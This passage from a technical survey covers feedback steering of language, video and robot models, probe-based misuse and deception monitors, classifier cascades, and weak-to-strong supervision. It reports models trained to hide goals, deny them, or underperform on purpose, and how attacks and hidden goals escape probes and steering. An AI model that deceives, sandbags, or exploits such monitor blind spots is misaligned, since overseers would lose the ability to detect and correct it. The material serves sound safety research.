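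Suppose each controlled layer halves any deviation, and the last two terms add at most 0.1 per layer. The accumulated error then never exceeds 0.2, because earlier errors keep shrinking. If each layer instead increased deviations by 20%, the same additions could bring the error above 100 after 30 layers.

The proof needs values of $L_k$ that hold for all activations the model reaches, and estimates from a sample of runs can't guarantee that. Skifstad and colleagues checked the bound on ten runs of Gemma-2-2B and did similar checks on two other models. Ten successes in ten independent runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

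The theorem also assumes a different controller from the one that produced the toxicity and truthfulness results. In the proof, the correction is $-K_k\delta z_k$, which responds to a deviation in any direction. The A-LQR formula responds only to the gap along $v_k$, so two activations with the same feature strength receive the same correction, however much they differ otherwise. The bound therefore doesn't directly cover A-LQR as people would use it.

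### Why a setpoint doesn't guarantee behaviour

Even a perfect bound on feature strength would not determine the model's behaviour, because the same relative target can affect the text very differently for different features. Skifstad and colleagues steered stories toward football and church at the same time, with the same relative target $\lambda$ for both. At $\lambda = 1$, football appeared in 61% of the stories and church in 18%. At $\lambda = 2.5$, the figures were 90% and 62%.

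The model's choice of words depends on many features besides the one the controller measures. Suppose the controller holds the measured feature, $\beta$, at 5, while $r$ combines other features that it doesn't measure. Suppose also that a toxic word becomes the most likely next token whenever $r$ is greater than $\beta$. A prompt with $r = 4$ is safe, but one with $r = 6$ produces the toxic word even though $\beta$ is at its setpoint. An attacker only has to find a prompt that raises $r$ above 5.

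The measured direction can also change meaning. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction for factual answers reversed in some conversations. After such a change, feedback would hold the wrong quantity steady.

### Steering video models with 64 variables

A text-to-video model starts with random noise and turns it into a video over several passes through its layers. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (Hong, Chan and colleagues, 2026) adapted A-LQR to these models. In Wan 2.1-14B, a 41-frame clip has about 88 million activation values at each layer, so a single full Jacobian would fill more than 30 petabytes.

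To avoid this, they compared activations on pairs of prompts with and without an unwanted feature, and kept the 64 directions that accounted for most of the differences. They then calculated how the layers act within those directions, without building the full Jacobian. In the main experiments, the controller measured the video's activations but applied its corrections to the representation of the text prompt.

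On a safety benchmark for Wan, the share of videos with prohibited content fell from 36.9% to 14.6%, while the best competing method reduced it to 26.1%. On another benchmark, the share for HunyuanVideo-1.5 fell from 31.5% to 12.2%, compared with 28.6% for the best competitor. The improvement was uneven. Pornographic content from Wan fell from 50% to 9.5%, but terrorism-related content from Hunyuan fell only from 32% to 24%, while a method that edits the model's weights reduced it to 16%. The steered Wan videos also differed more from the originals than those of competing methods did, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the larger changes needed to remove harmful content.

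The error bound has two extra terms for the discarded dimensions. One covers the part of the feature direction that lies outside the 64 directions that were kept. If those 64 contain 81% of the feature direction's squared length, the true strength is 0.9 times the measured strength plus an unmeasured remainder. Holding the measurement at 10 therefore fixes 9 units of the true strength, but the remainder can still change.

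The other term is a limit on how much the discarded dimensions can disturb the 64 that the controller tracks. The discarded dimensions are unmodeled dynamics, like those that cause spillover in a flexible structure. Balanced truncation provides a formula for the error from discarded variables, but this theorem assumes that a limit exists. Hong and colleagues say their guarantee covers only inputs that stay within the limit, and they recommend combining the method with prompt filtering or checks on the finished video.

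### Steering robots

Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, used the same approach on models that predict both a robot's movements and what its cameras will see. They moved the camera, changed the gripper's starting position or added noise to the images, then steered the activations toward those from undisturbed runs. The table shows how often the simulated robots completed their tasks:

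| Model and disturbance | No steering | Fixed vector | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera angle | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper position | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy, image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT, gripper position | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT, image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA, camera angle | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
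| LingBot-VA, gripper position | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA, image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

Feedback did better than a fixed vector in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was image noise in Cosmos-Policy. The researchers suggest that a fixed vector was enough there because noisy and clean images were so clearly separated in the model's activations. Each figure comes from 90 to 150 trials and has a standard error of roughly four or five points, so most of the individual differences are uncertain.

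In LingBot-VA, activations from disturbed and undisturbed runs were barely distinguishable, so the steering directions carried little information. Under image noise, steering with a fixed vector reduced success from 59% to 38%. With feedback, success fell only to 56%, so feedback avoided most of the harm but didn't make a poor direction useful.

Feedback also did better than constant steering in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Its controller, trained by reinforcement learning, kept the path of a robot's arm high enough while still letting the robot place an object and close a door.

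### Safe regions and barriers

Other methods define a safe region of activations and intervene when the model leaves it. These have the strongest claims to formal guarantees.

*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Alonso, 2024) trains a linear probe at each layer to score an attribute such as toxicity. If an activation's score falls outside a chosen range, the method moves the activation back inside, much like the feedback formula with an allowed band. In tests with ranges only 0.02 wide, centred on values from 0.01 to 0.99, the steered activations consistently scored within the range. The method guarantees the probe's score only immediately after the correction. Since the same probes calculated the corrections and scored the results, the test mainly confirms that the arithmetic works and can't show whether the probes detect toxicity correctly.

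Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, replace the linear probe with a small neural network. Its score $b(h)$ is positive when it classes the activation $h$ as safe and negative when it classes it as unsafe. They then apply a control barrier function, a tool from robotics that limits how quickly a system may approach the edge of its safe region:

$$\nabla b(h)^\top u + \alpha\, b(h) \ge 0$$

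Here $u$ is the change in the activation from one token to the next, and $\nabla b(h)^\top u$ is the resulting change in the score. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a score of 2 may fall by at most 0.2 per token, and a score of −2 must rise by at least 0.2. If the model's own change would break this rule, the controller makes the smallest adjustment that satisfies it.

Tran and colleagues prove that activations in the learned safe region stay there and that those outside move back toward it. The proof assumes that, over one small step, the activation changes exactly as the controller directs. In a real model, the next activation also depends on which token the model picks. The guaranteed return can also be slow. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.01, so the theorem guarantees only that a violation shrinks by about 1% per token, and 37% of it could remain after 100 tokens.

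In practice the method often worked much faster than that. Across nine known attack methods, the share of attacks that made Ministral-8B produce harmful text fell from 51.2% to 0.8%. The training data included the same nine methods, though with different harmful requests. Tran and colleagues also tested an attack that adapts to the defence, which they had kept out of training. It still succeeded 19.6% of the time against Ministral-8B, down from 74%, and 53% of the time against Gemma-2-9B, down from 70%.

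Raising $\alpha$ strengthens the defence but makes the model less useful. In Qwen2-1.5B, raising it from 0.01 to 1 reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 24.8% to 2.7%. At $\alpha = 1$, the model refused 77% of harmless test prompts, compared with 28% without steering, and its MMLU score fell from the original 55.7 to 37.8.

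## How well can a small probe monitor a much larger model?

On some tasks, a probe now catches more misuse than a separate language model reading the same conversation, while using a tiny fraction of the computation. But its accuracy can fall sharply on text unlike its training data, and it can't detect what the model's activations don't reveal. Anthropic therefore uses a probe mainly to choose which conversations a larger classifier should check.

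### Training a probe

To train a probe, a designer collects texts that people or a language model have labelled as harmful or harmless, runs the large model on them, and records the activations at one or more layers. The probe turns an activation $h$ into an estimated probability of harm:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to make $p$ high for harmful texts and low for harmless ones. The large model stays unchanged. The penalty for a harmful text is $-\log p$, which is about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and 2.3 when $p$ is 0.1, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties.

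The designer then picks a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but causes more false alarms. Researchers often summarise a probe's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for a probe that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect probe.

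A text produces one activation per token, and the designer has to combine, or pool, them into a single score. If $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens, common choices are

$$\text{mean: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j, \qquad \text{maximum: } \max_j s_j, \qquad \text{attention: } \frac{\sum_j e^{a_j} s_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

In attention pooling, a second trained vector $q$ sets each token's weight through $a_j = q^\top h_j$, so the probe can learn to give more weight to the tokens that matter most.

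Suppose a text contains ten harmful tokens that score 5, and every other token scores −1. If $a_j$ is 3 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, each harmful token gets about 20 times the weight of a harmless one.

| Length of text | Mean | Attention | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 2.00 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.94 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 100,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.99 | 5 |

With a threshold of 0, the mean misses the harmful passage in the 1,000-token text, and attention misses it in the longest text. The maximum always catches it, but a single harmless token with a high score can set off a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a high score, a harmless prompt of a million tokens would trigger the alarm 63% of the time. A compromise is to average the scores within a short sliding window and take the highest average. With a ten-token window,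 the harmful passage still scores 5, but a single high-scoring harmless token has only a tenth of its former effect.

A probe that runs while the model is writing is also hard to train because labels usually apply to whole conversations. If a harmful and a harmless conversation begin with the same innocent question, ordinary training pushes the score for that question toward 50%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by giving the highest-scoring tokens the most weight in training. An innocent opening then adds little to the penalty, even if the conversation later becomes harmful.

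### Reusing the large model's work

A probe needs less computation than a separate text classifier because it uses representations the large model has already computed, while the classifier has to process the conversation from scratch. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

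The accuracy gained from this reuse depends on how much computation the classifier adds. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared classifiers on prompts about biological weapons. The better linear probes were about as accurate as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. A copy of the model's last layer, retrained as a classifier and sharing all the layers below it with the model, slightly outperformed a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size.

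*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe succeeds because it sees information found only in the activations that produced the answer. The study used four models of 12 to 32 billion parameters. The monitors were low-rank adapters that read the model's stored activations after a conversation had finished. Each monitor had to predict whether a user's hint, or an instruction hidden in a software tool's output, had changed the model's answer.

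They trained some monitors on the original activations and others on activations from an altered version of the same conversation, such as one with paraphrased text, different formatting or an added system prompt. The original activations always gave the best result, but never beat the best altered version by more than 0.014 AUROC. Their advantage was larger for conversations in which paraphrasing would have changed the model's answer.

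On these tasks, most of the useful information comes from having a capable model read the conversation, and it matters little whether this happens during the original run or afterwards. The probe's main advantage is that it uses the reading from the original run, so the developer doesn't have to pay for another.

### From short prompts to long ones

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on invented conversations and tested them on six collections of different material, including medical notes and records of software tool use.

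Probes that used attention pooling did best in development, and the leading probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on the test collections. They performed comparably to language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters that read the text, while using about a millionth of the computation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best text classifier. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples of the kind of material the probe would later monitor noticeably improved its performance.

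Google DeepMind faced a more severe version of this problem when it built probes for Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes, mostly on short prompts, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on long prompts, in which a request appears before, after or among large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also tested the probes on conversations that become malicious over several turns, and on attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

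| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Probe with maximum pooling | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| Attention within sliding windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
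| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

Mean and attention pooling failed on long prompts much as in the worked example, and taking the maximum caused many more false alarms. Sliding windows largely solved both problems without training on long texts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

Pooling helped much less with disguised attacks. The sliding-window probe still missed 42% of them, although its overall error was only 2.6%. The overall error is low because Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting is reasonable for a service with mostly harmless users, but it makes the overall error a poor measure of how many attacks get through.

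### Current models

Probes have since improved, mainly through larger and more varied training sets. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe with about 350,000 parameters for Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. The probe keeps a small running memory, so each score can depend on earlier parts of the conversation. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled passages from conversations, each containing one request, action or explanation.

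The researchers set the thresholds so that no more than 5% of harmless validation conversations would raise an alarm. The probe then caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test set, while the general language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7% by reading the text. The test favours the probe somewhat. The same automated procedure labelled the training and test passages, so part of the probe's advantage may come from learning how that procedure separates harmful passages from harmless ones. The researchers also left out passages that the procedure could not clearly label, which were probably among the hardest.

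On other material, the probe's advantage was smaller or reversed. For single requests outside a conversation, Kimi K3 and two other language models were more accurate than the probe at low false-alarm rates. The probe also flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while each language model flagged less than 0.1%.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of all attack attempts had succeeded. With it, only 0.56% would have succeeded without raising an alarm by the end of the model's response. Yet for 16 of the 88 forbidden goals in the test, at least one successful attack still went unnoticed, which would be enough for an attacker who needed only one working method.

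### Detecting deception

A deception probe tries to detect whether the model itself is being deceptive. In a widely cited example, summarised in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of models told to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in situations where a model deceived without being told to, such as insider trading. McKenzie and colleagues cite the work as evidence that probes can reliably detect deception across varied datasets. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, note that probes of this type did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

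*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, and its results are more encouraging. The team assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts a well-known fact or something established earlier in the conversation. They trained probes on them for nine models, including Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, and used the probes to monitor AI agents.

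In each test, an agent had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions for a hidden side task. After every action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They compared the probe's score when the model's answer was "Yes" with its score when the answer was "No". In one set of 14 scenarios, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that read the agent's actions. The gap was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate. On Qwen3.5-397B, the share of steps flagged after the side task began was at least 25 percentage points higher for the best probe than for Kimi K3.

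The text monitors couldn't see the agents' written reasoning, so these results don't show that probes beat monitors that can see it. The researchers also set the 1% thresholds on the test data. In longer tasks, the general question caused false alarms, so they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task. A designer can't tailor the question this way without knowing what kind of misconduct to expect.

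Accuracy kept rising as the researchers added training data, up to the full set. Probes did far worse on the smallest model in each family than on larger ones, which suggests that a larger model can be easier to monitor even though the probe is smaller by comparison.

### Labels, topics and intent

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of training texts, which may not be what the designer meant by the labels. In handwritten tests, the probe built by McKenzie and colleagues classed a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not when they removed the word "emergency". Approving language could lower the probe's score, as in a request about "responsible money laundering". GPT-4o labelled both the training and test conversations, so a high test score partly shows that the probe reproduces GPT-4o's judgement. The researchers checked some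 of these labels by hand and found substantial agreement.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that simple classifiers based on short word sequences detected malicious prompts about as well as trained probes did. After further tests on texts with the harmful meaning removed, they concluded that the probes had learned trigger words and the typical form of instructions. Such a probe can fail on prompts that lack these patterns, even if it does well on a test set that shares them. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) raises the same concern about probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, though it reports that larger training sets narrow the gap in performance.

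Work on deception probes commonly confuses making false statements with intending to deceive. An actor rehearsing a villain's lines says false things without trying to deceive anyone, as does a translator working on someone else's lie. *Position* (2026) reports that deception probes often raised false alarms in harmless cases like these, including sarcasm and games in which the user asks for wrong answers only. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) traces part of the problem to training data, noting that some probes presented as deception detectors effectively learn to detect lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the confusion by trying to detect only statements that the model believes are false. They don't claim to detect misleading statements that are true.

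Deception also takes several forms, which a model can represent differently, although some of these representations overlap heavily (Natarajan et al., 2026, cited in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*). *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that detectors often fail on kinds of lie they weren't trained on, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. Results from Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that varied training data can prevent many of these failures. They trained their probes mostly on lies that a reader could spot, but the probes also detected many that a reader couldn't. On politically sensitive questions, for instance, all their probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest.

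### What activations don't reveal

A model's hidden goal can be unobservable to a probe, just as a garage's temperature is to a thermostat whose reading it doesn't affect.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. With free-tier customers, it behaved like the original model. When enterprise customers asked about the goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When free-tier customers asked, the model also denied the goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of those denials, so an auditor who tested only free-tier conversations would have missed the goal. The goal was still in the model's weights, but nothing in those conversations had activated it. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free-tier customers doesn't "believe"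 it has the goal.

The probe also did badly on a model trained to underperform deliberately in mathematics and to deny it. The probe's AUROC was 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Further tests suggested that the model might not have believed it had the goal of underperforming until it saw the example.

A model may also behave badly without any inner conflict for a probe to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two versions of Mistral 7B that are equally hostile to users. The probes caught both models when they processed justifications written by someone else, but missed one when it produced its own.

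A larger probe can help if the activations contain the information in a complicated form. On Kimi K3, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.89 in the hidden-task tests, while probes that combined information across many layers and tokens reached 0.98. But if the activations are the same whether or not the model has a hidden goal, no probe can tell the two cases apart.

### Choosing what a larger classifier checks

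Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. If the service blocked every flagged request, it would block about eleven harmless requests for each harmful one.

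The same probe is much more useful if its alarms only send requests to a larger classifier, which then runs on just 0.11% of traffic. A false alarm then uses a little extra computation instead of causing a wrongful refusal, so the designer can also lower the probe's threshold. Suppose this raises the catch rate to 99% and the false-alarm rate to 5%. Suppose also that the larger classifier catches 95% of harmful requests, flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the probe.

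| System | Share of traffic the larger classifier reads | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, high threshold | 0% | 90 | 1,000 |
| Larger classifier alone | 100% | 95 | 1,000 |
| Probe with high threshold, then classifier | 0.11% | 86 | 1 |
| Probe with low threshold, then classifier | 5% | 94 | 50 |

With the low threshold, this two-stage system, called a cascade, catches almost as many harmful requests as the larger classifier alone and blocks a twentieth as many harmless ones. The probe only has to score nearly all the harmful requests in the top 5%, which is much easier than deciding which requests are harmful.

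Cunningham and colleagues give the cost of a cascade, in their study of reusing representations, as

$$\text{cost} = c_1 + f c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of traffic that reaches the second. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as running the monitored model and the larger classifier 25%, sending on 5% of traffic costs 1.35% in total.

The benefit of combining two stages depends on their making different mistakes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues found that two text classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than a probe's scores agreed with a text classifier's. Combining the probe with a small text classifier also stopped more recorded attacks than combining the two text classifiers.

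The full system in Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads every conversation and passes those with high scores to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. In a month-long trial on real traffic, which recorded the system's verdicts without acting on them, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The system would have refused 0.05% of traffic, less than a hundredth of what the probe passed on. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to break the system. It adds about 1% to the compute used, compared with 23.7% for the previous version.

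Cascades can also use the probe alone for clear cases. Kramár and colleagues treat very low probe scores as harmless and very high ones as attacks, and use a language model only for scores in between. Combining their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty was large. Their work informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that Anthropic uses a two-stage system for cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 5, in which a probe screens all traffic and a language model checks what the probe flags.

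### Running probes on live traffic

A probe needs very little computation, but adding one to a live service can slow the service or require more hardware. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four graphics processors and held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, sharing those processors with the probe cut output by 4.8% and increased the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut output by only 0.6%, but required a fifth processor.

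A service can avoid the delay by letting the probe lag behind the model, but it may then send out harmful text before the probe flags it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software that offers both arrangements. The software also requires the designer to choose whether the service releases the unchecked text or stops the response when a probe takes too long.

The same model produces slightly different activations depending on how many requests the hardware processes together and how it rounds numbers. These differences had little effect on probes' overall accuracy when Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes under one configuration and tested them under others. Some individual verdicts changed, but changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

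The probe's misses are harder to measure. In a cascade that sends on only high scores, the larger classifier never receives a harmful request that scores low, so it can't correct the mistake. In their study of reusing representations, Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers may find it easier to fool the weaker first stage. A developer could check for misses by sending a random sample of unflagged requests to the larger classifier. But in the example with the high threshold, only 10 harmful requests remain among nearly a million unflagged ones, so a sample of 100,000 would contain about one. That sample would be about 90 times as large as the set of requests the probe had flagged.

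## Can a weaker supervisor train a stronger model to behave well?

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels usually ends up more accurate than its supervisor. The size of the gain depends on the task and on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. The strong model can average out random errors but tends to learn systematic ones. The experiments measure average accuracy, and none of them establishes a limit on how badly the strong model can behave on a particular input.

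### Less capable, not just smaller

A weaker supervisor is smaller in capability, whatever its parameter count. It acts through training, not while the finished model runs. Gain and phase margins describe a feedback loop running in real time, so they have little bearing on this kind of supervision.

Other lessons do apply to weak supervision. Training corrects only the faults that the supervisor's labels reveal, just as a thermostat controls only the temperature at its sensor. Ashby's counting argument implies that a supervisor can't specify different behaviour for two situations it can't distinguish. A weak supervisor, like a steering vector or a 26-byte adapter, may work mainly by selecting abilities that the large model already has.

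### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They let a small model stand in for the people:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for a task, then use it to label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a strong model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
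3. Fine-tune another copy of the strong model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They summarise the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the supervisor's wrong labels did no harm. Scores of 60%, 61% and 62% also give 0.5, so the PGR doesn't show how large the improvement is.

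Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

| Task | What the student learns | PGR with plain training on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | To classify text, for example by sentiment or ethics | Above 0.2 even across very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
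| Chess puzzles | To find the best first move | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 across some small gaps |
| Reward modelling | To predict which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

The poor result on reward modelling matters most for alignment, because developers use reward models to train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work badly on superhuman models without new techniques.

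They tried several improvements. The most successful one on the language benchmarks adds a second term to the training penalty:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(p, y_{\text{weak}}) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(p, \hat p)$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, $p$ is the student's prediction, $y_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak label, and $\hat p$ is the student's prediction rounded to a definite yes or no. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 80%, the weak label is "no", and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The two terms together pull the student toward 75% "yes", so it keeps its answer. This method raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. It works when the student's confident disagreements are mostly right, but it would also preserve the student's confident mistakes.

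Training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, helped on chess. It gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. For reward modelling, training the student first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results may be too optimistic. The students in the experiment were fairly bad at predicting a small model's mistakes, but future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. The students had also probably seen human answers to similar questions during pretraining, so their knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out.

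An experiment with images partly addresses the second concern. The student had learned from unlabeled images, and the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42.

### How a student can outperform its teacher

One explanation is that the student can correct a wrong label by learning from similar examples with correct labels. Suppose a teacher mislabels 30% of examples at random, and the student in effect takes a majority vote among nine similar examples. The vote is right about 90% of the time. But if the teacher gets every question about drug doses wrong, all nine labels are wrong and the vote is too. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) makes this idea precise, and its central condition is that examples with a wrong label, or with none, have many similar examples that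 are labelled correctly.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tie the student's gain to its disagreement with the teacher. They consider tasks where the answer is a number and measure the difference between two models as the average squared difference between their answers. The misfit is the difference between the trained student and its teacher. They prove that

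$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

The proof is geometric. In a simple example, each point on a plane represents a possible way of answering, and the student can reach only the points on the horizontal axis. The correct answers are at $(3, 0)$ and the teacher is at $(5, 4)$, so the teacher's error, measured as squared distance, is $2^2 + 4^2 = 20$. Training moves the student to the reachable point nearest the teacher, which is $(5, 0)$. The misfit, the squared distance between student and teacher, is 16, and the student's remaining error is 4. The student's error is smaller than the teacher's because the student can't reproduce the vertical part of the teacher's error.

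The theorem requires the set of points the student can reach to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. This holds when training adjusts only the model's last linear layer. The correct answers must also be in that set. If they were at $(3, 3)$ instead, training on the teacher's labels would produce a student with an error of 13, compared with the teacher's 5. In experiments on artificial data and on predicting properties of molecules, the gain closely matched the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification.

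Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the student will do better than the teacher, and the student may still do badly. A developer can measure the misfit without any correct labels, but needs them to measure the teacher's error. With the teacher at $(5, 4)$, the misfit is 16 whether the correct answers are at $(3, 0)$ or $(30, 0)$, but the student's remaining error is 4 in the first case and 625 in the second.

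A teacher's accuracy is also a poor guide to how good its student will be. A teacher at $(7, 2)$ has the same error of 20 as the one at $(5, 4)$, but its student ends up at $(7, 0)$ with an error of 16 instead of 4. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove general results of this kind for students that learn linearly. They construct two situations with identical inputs, identical weak labels and the same trained student. In one, learning from the supervisor lowers the error by 3, and in the other it raises the error by 1. A developer cannot work out which situation applies from unlabelled data, however much of it they have.

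A developer choosing among supervisors needs some correct labels. Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. A few correct labels could therefore be enough to choose a supervisor for a very large model, provided someone can supply them.

### When the teacher's errors are learnable

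Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of errors matters by comparing sets of labels with the same accuracy. In one experiment, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's predictions perfectly. Students barely improved on these supervisors. When they instead flipped correct labels at random to give the same accuracy, the students became much more accurate than the labels they were trained on.

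They then made imitation trivial on the language tasks by adding the supervisor's opinion to each prompt. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.05. A model that could predict its human raters' opinions well would be in a similar position, because repeating those opinions would score as well in training as giving correct answers.

Longer training can make the problem worse. When the student was much more capable than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires correct labels. In the theoretical analysis in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025), the student's performance drifts toward the supervisor's unless something constrains the training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On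 the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for a simplified model that good pretraining makes the early improvement possible and that the supervisor's bias sets the level at which it stops.

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, however, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

Average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most for safety. Suppose a supervisor labels 98% of programs correctly but approves every one with a certain kind of security hole. A student that learns the same rule will also score 98% and approve every such program. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a strong model may inherit, amplify, or confidently act on errors its supervisor can't detect. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) acknowledges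 that a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment, but didn't test this.

### Reasoning and better labels

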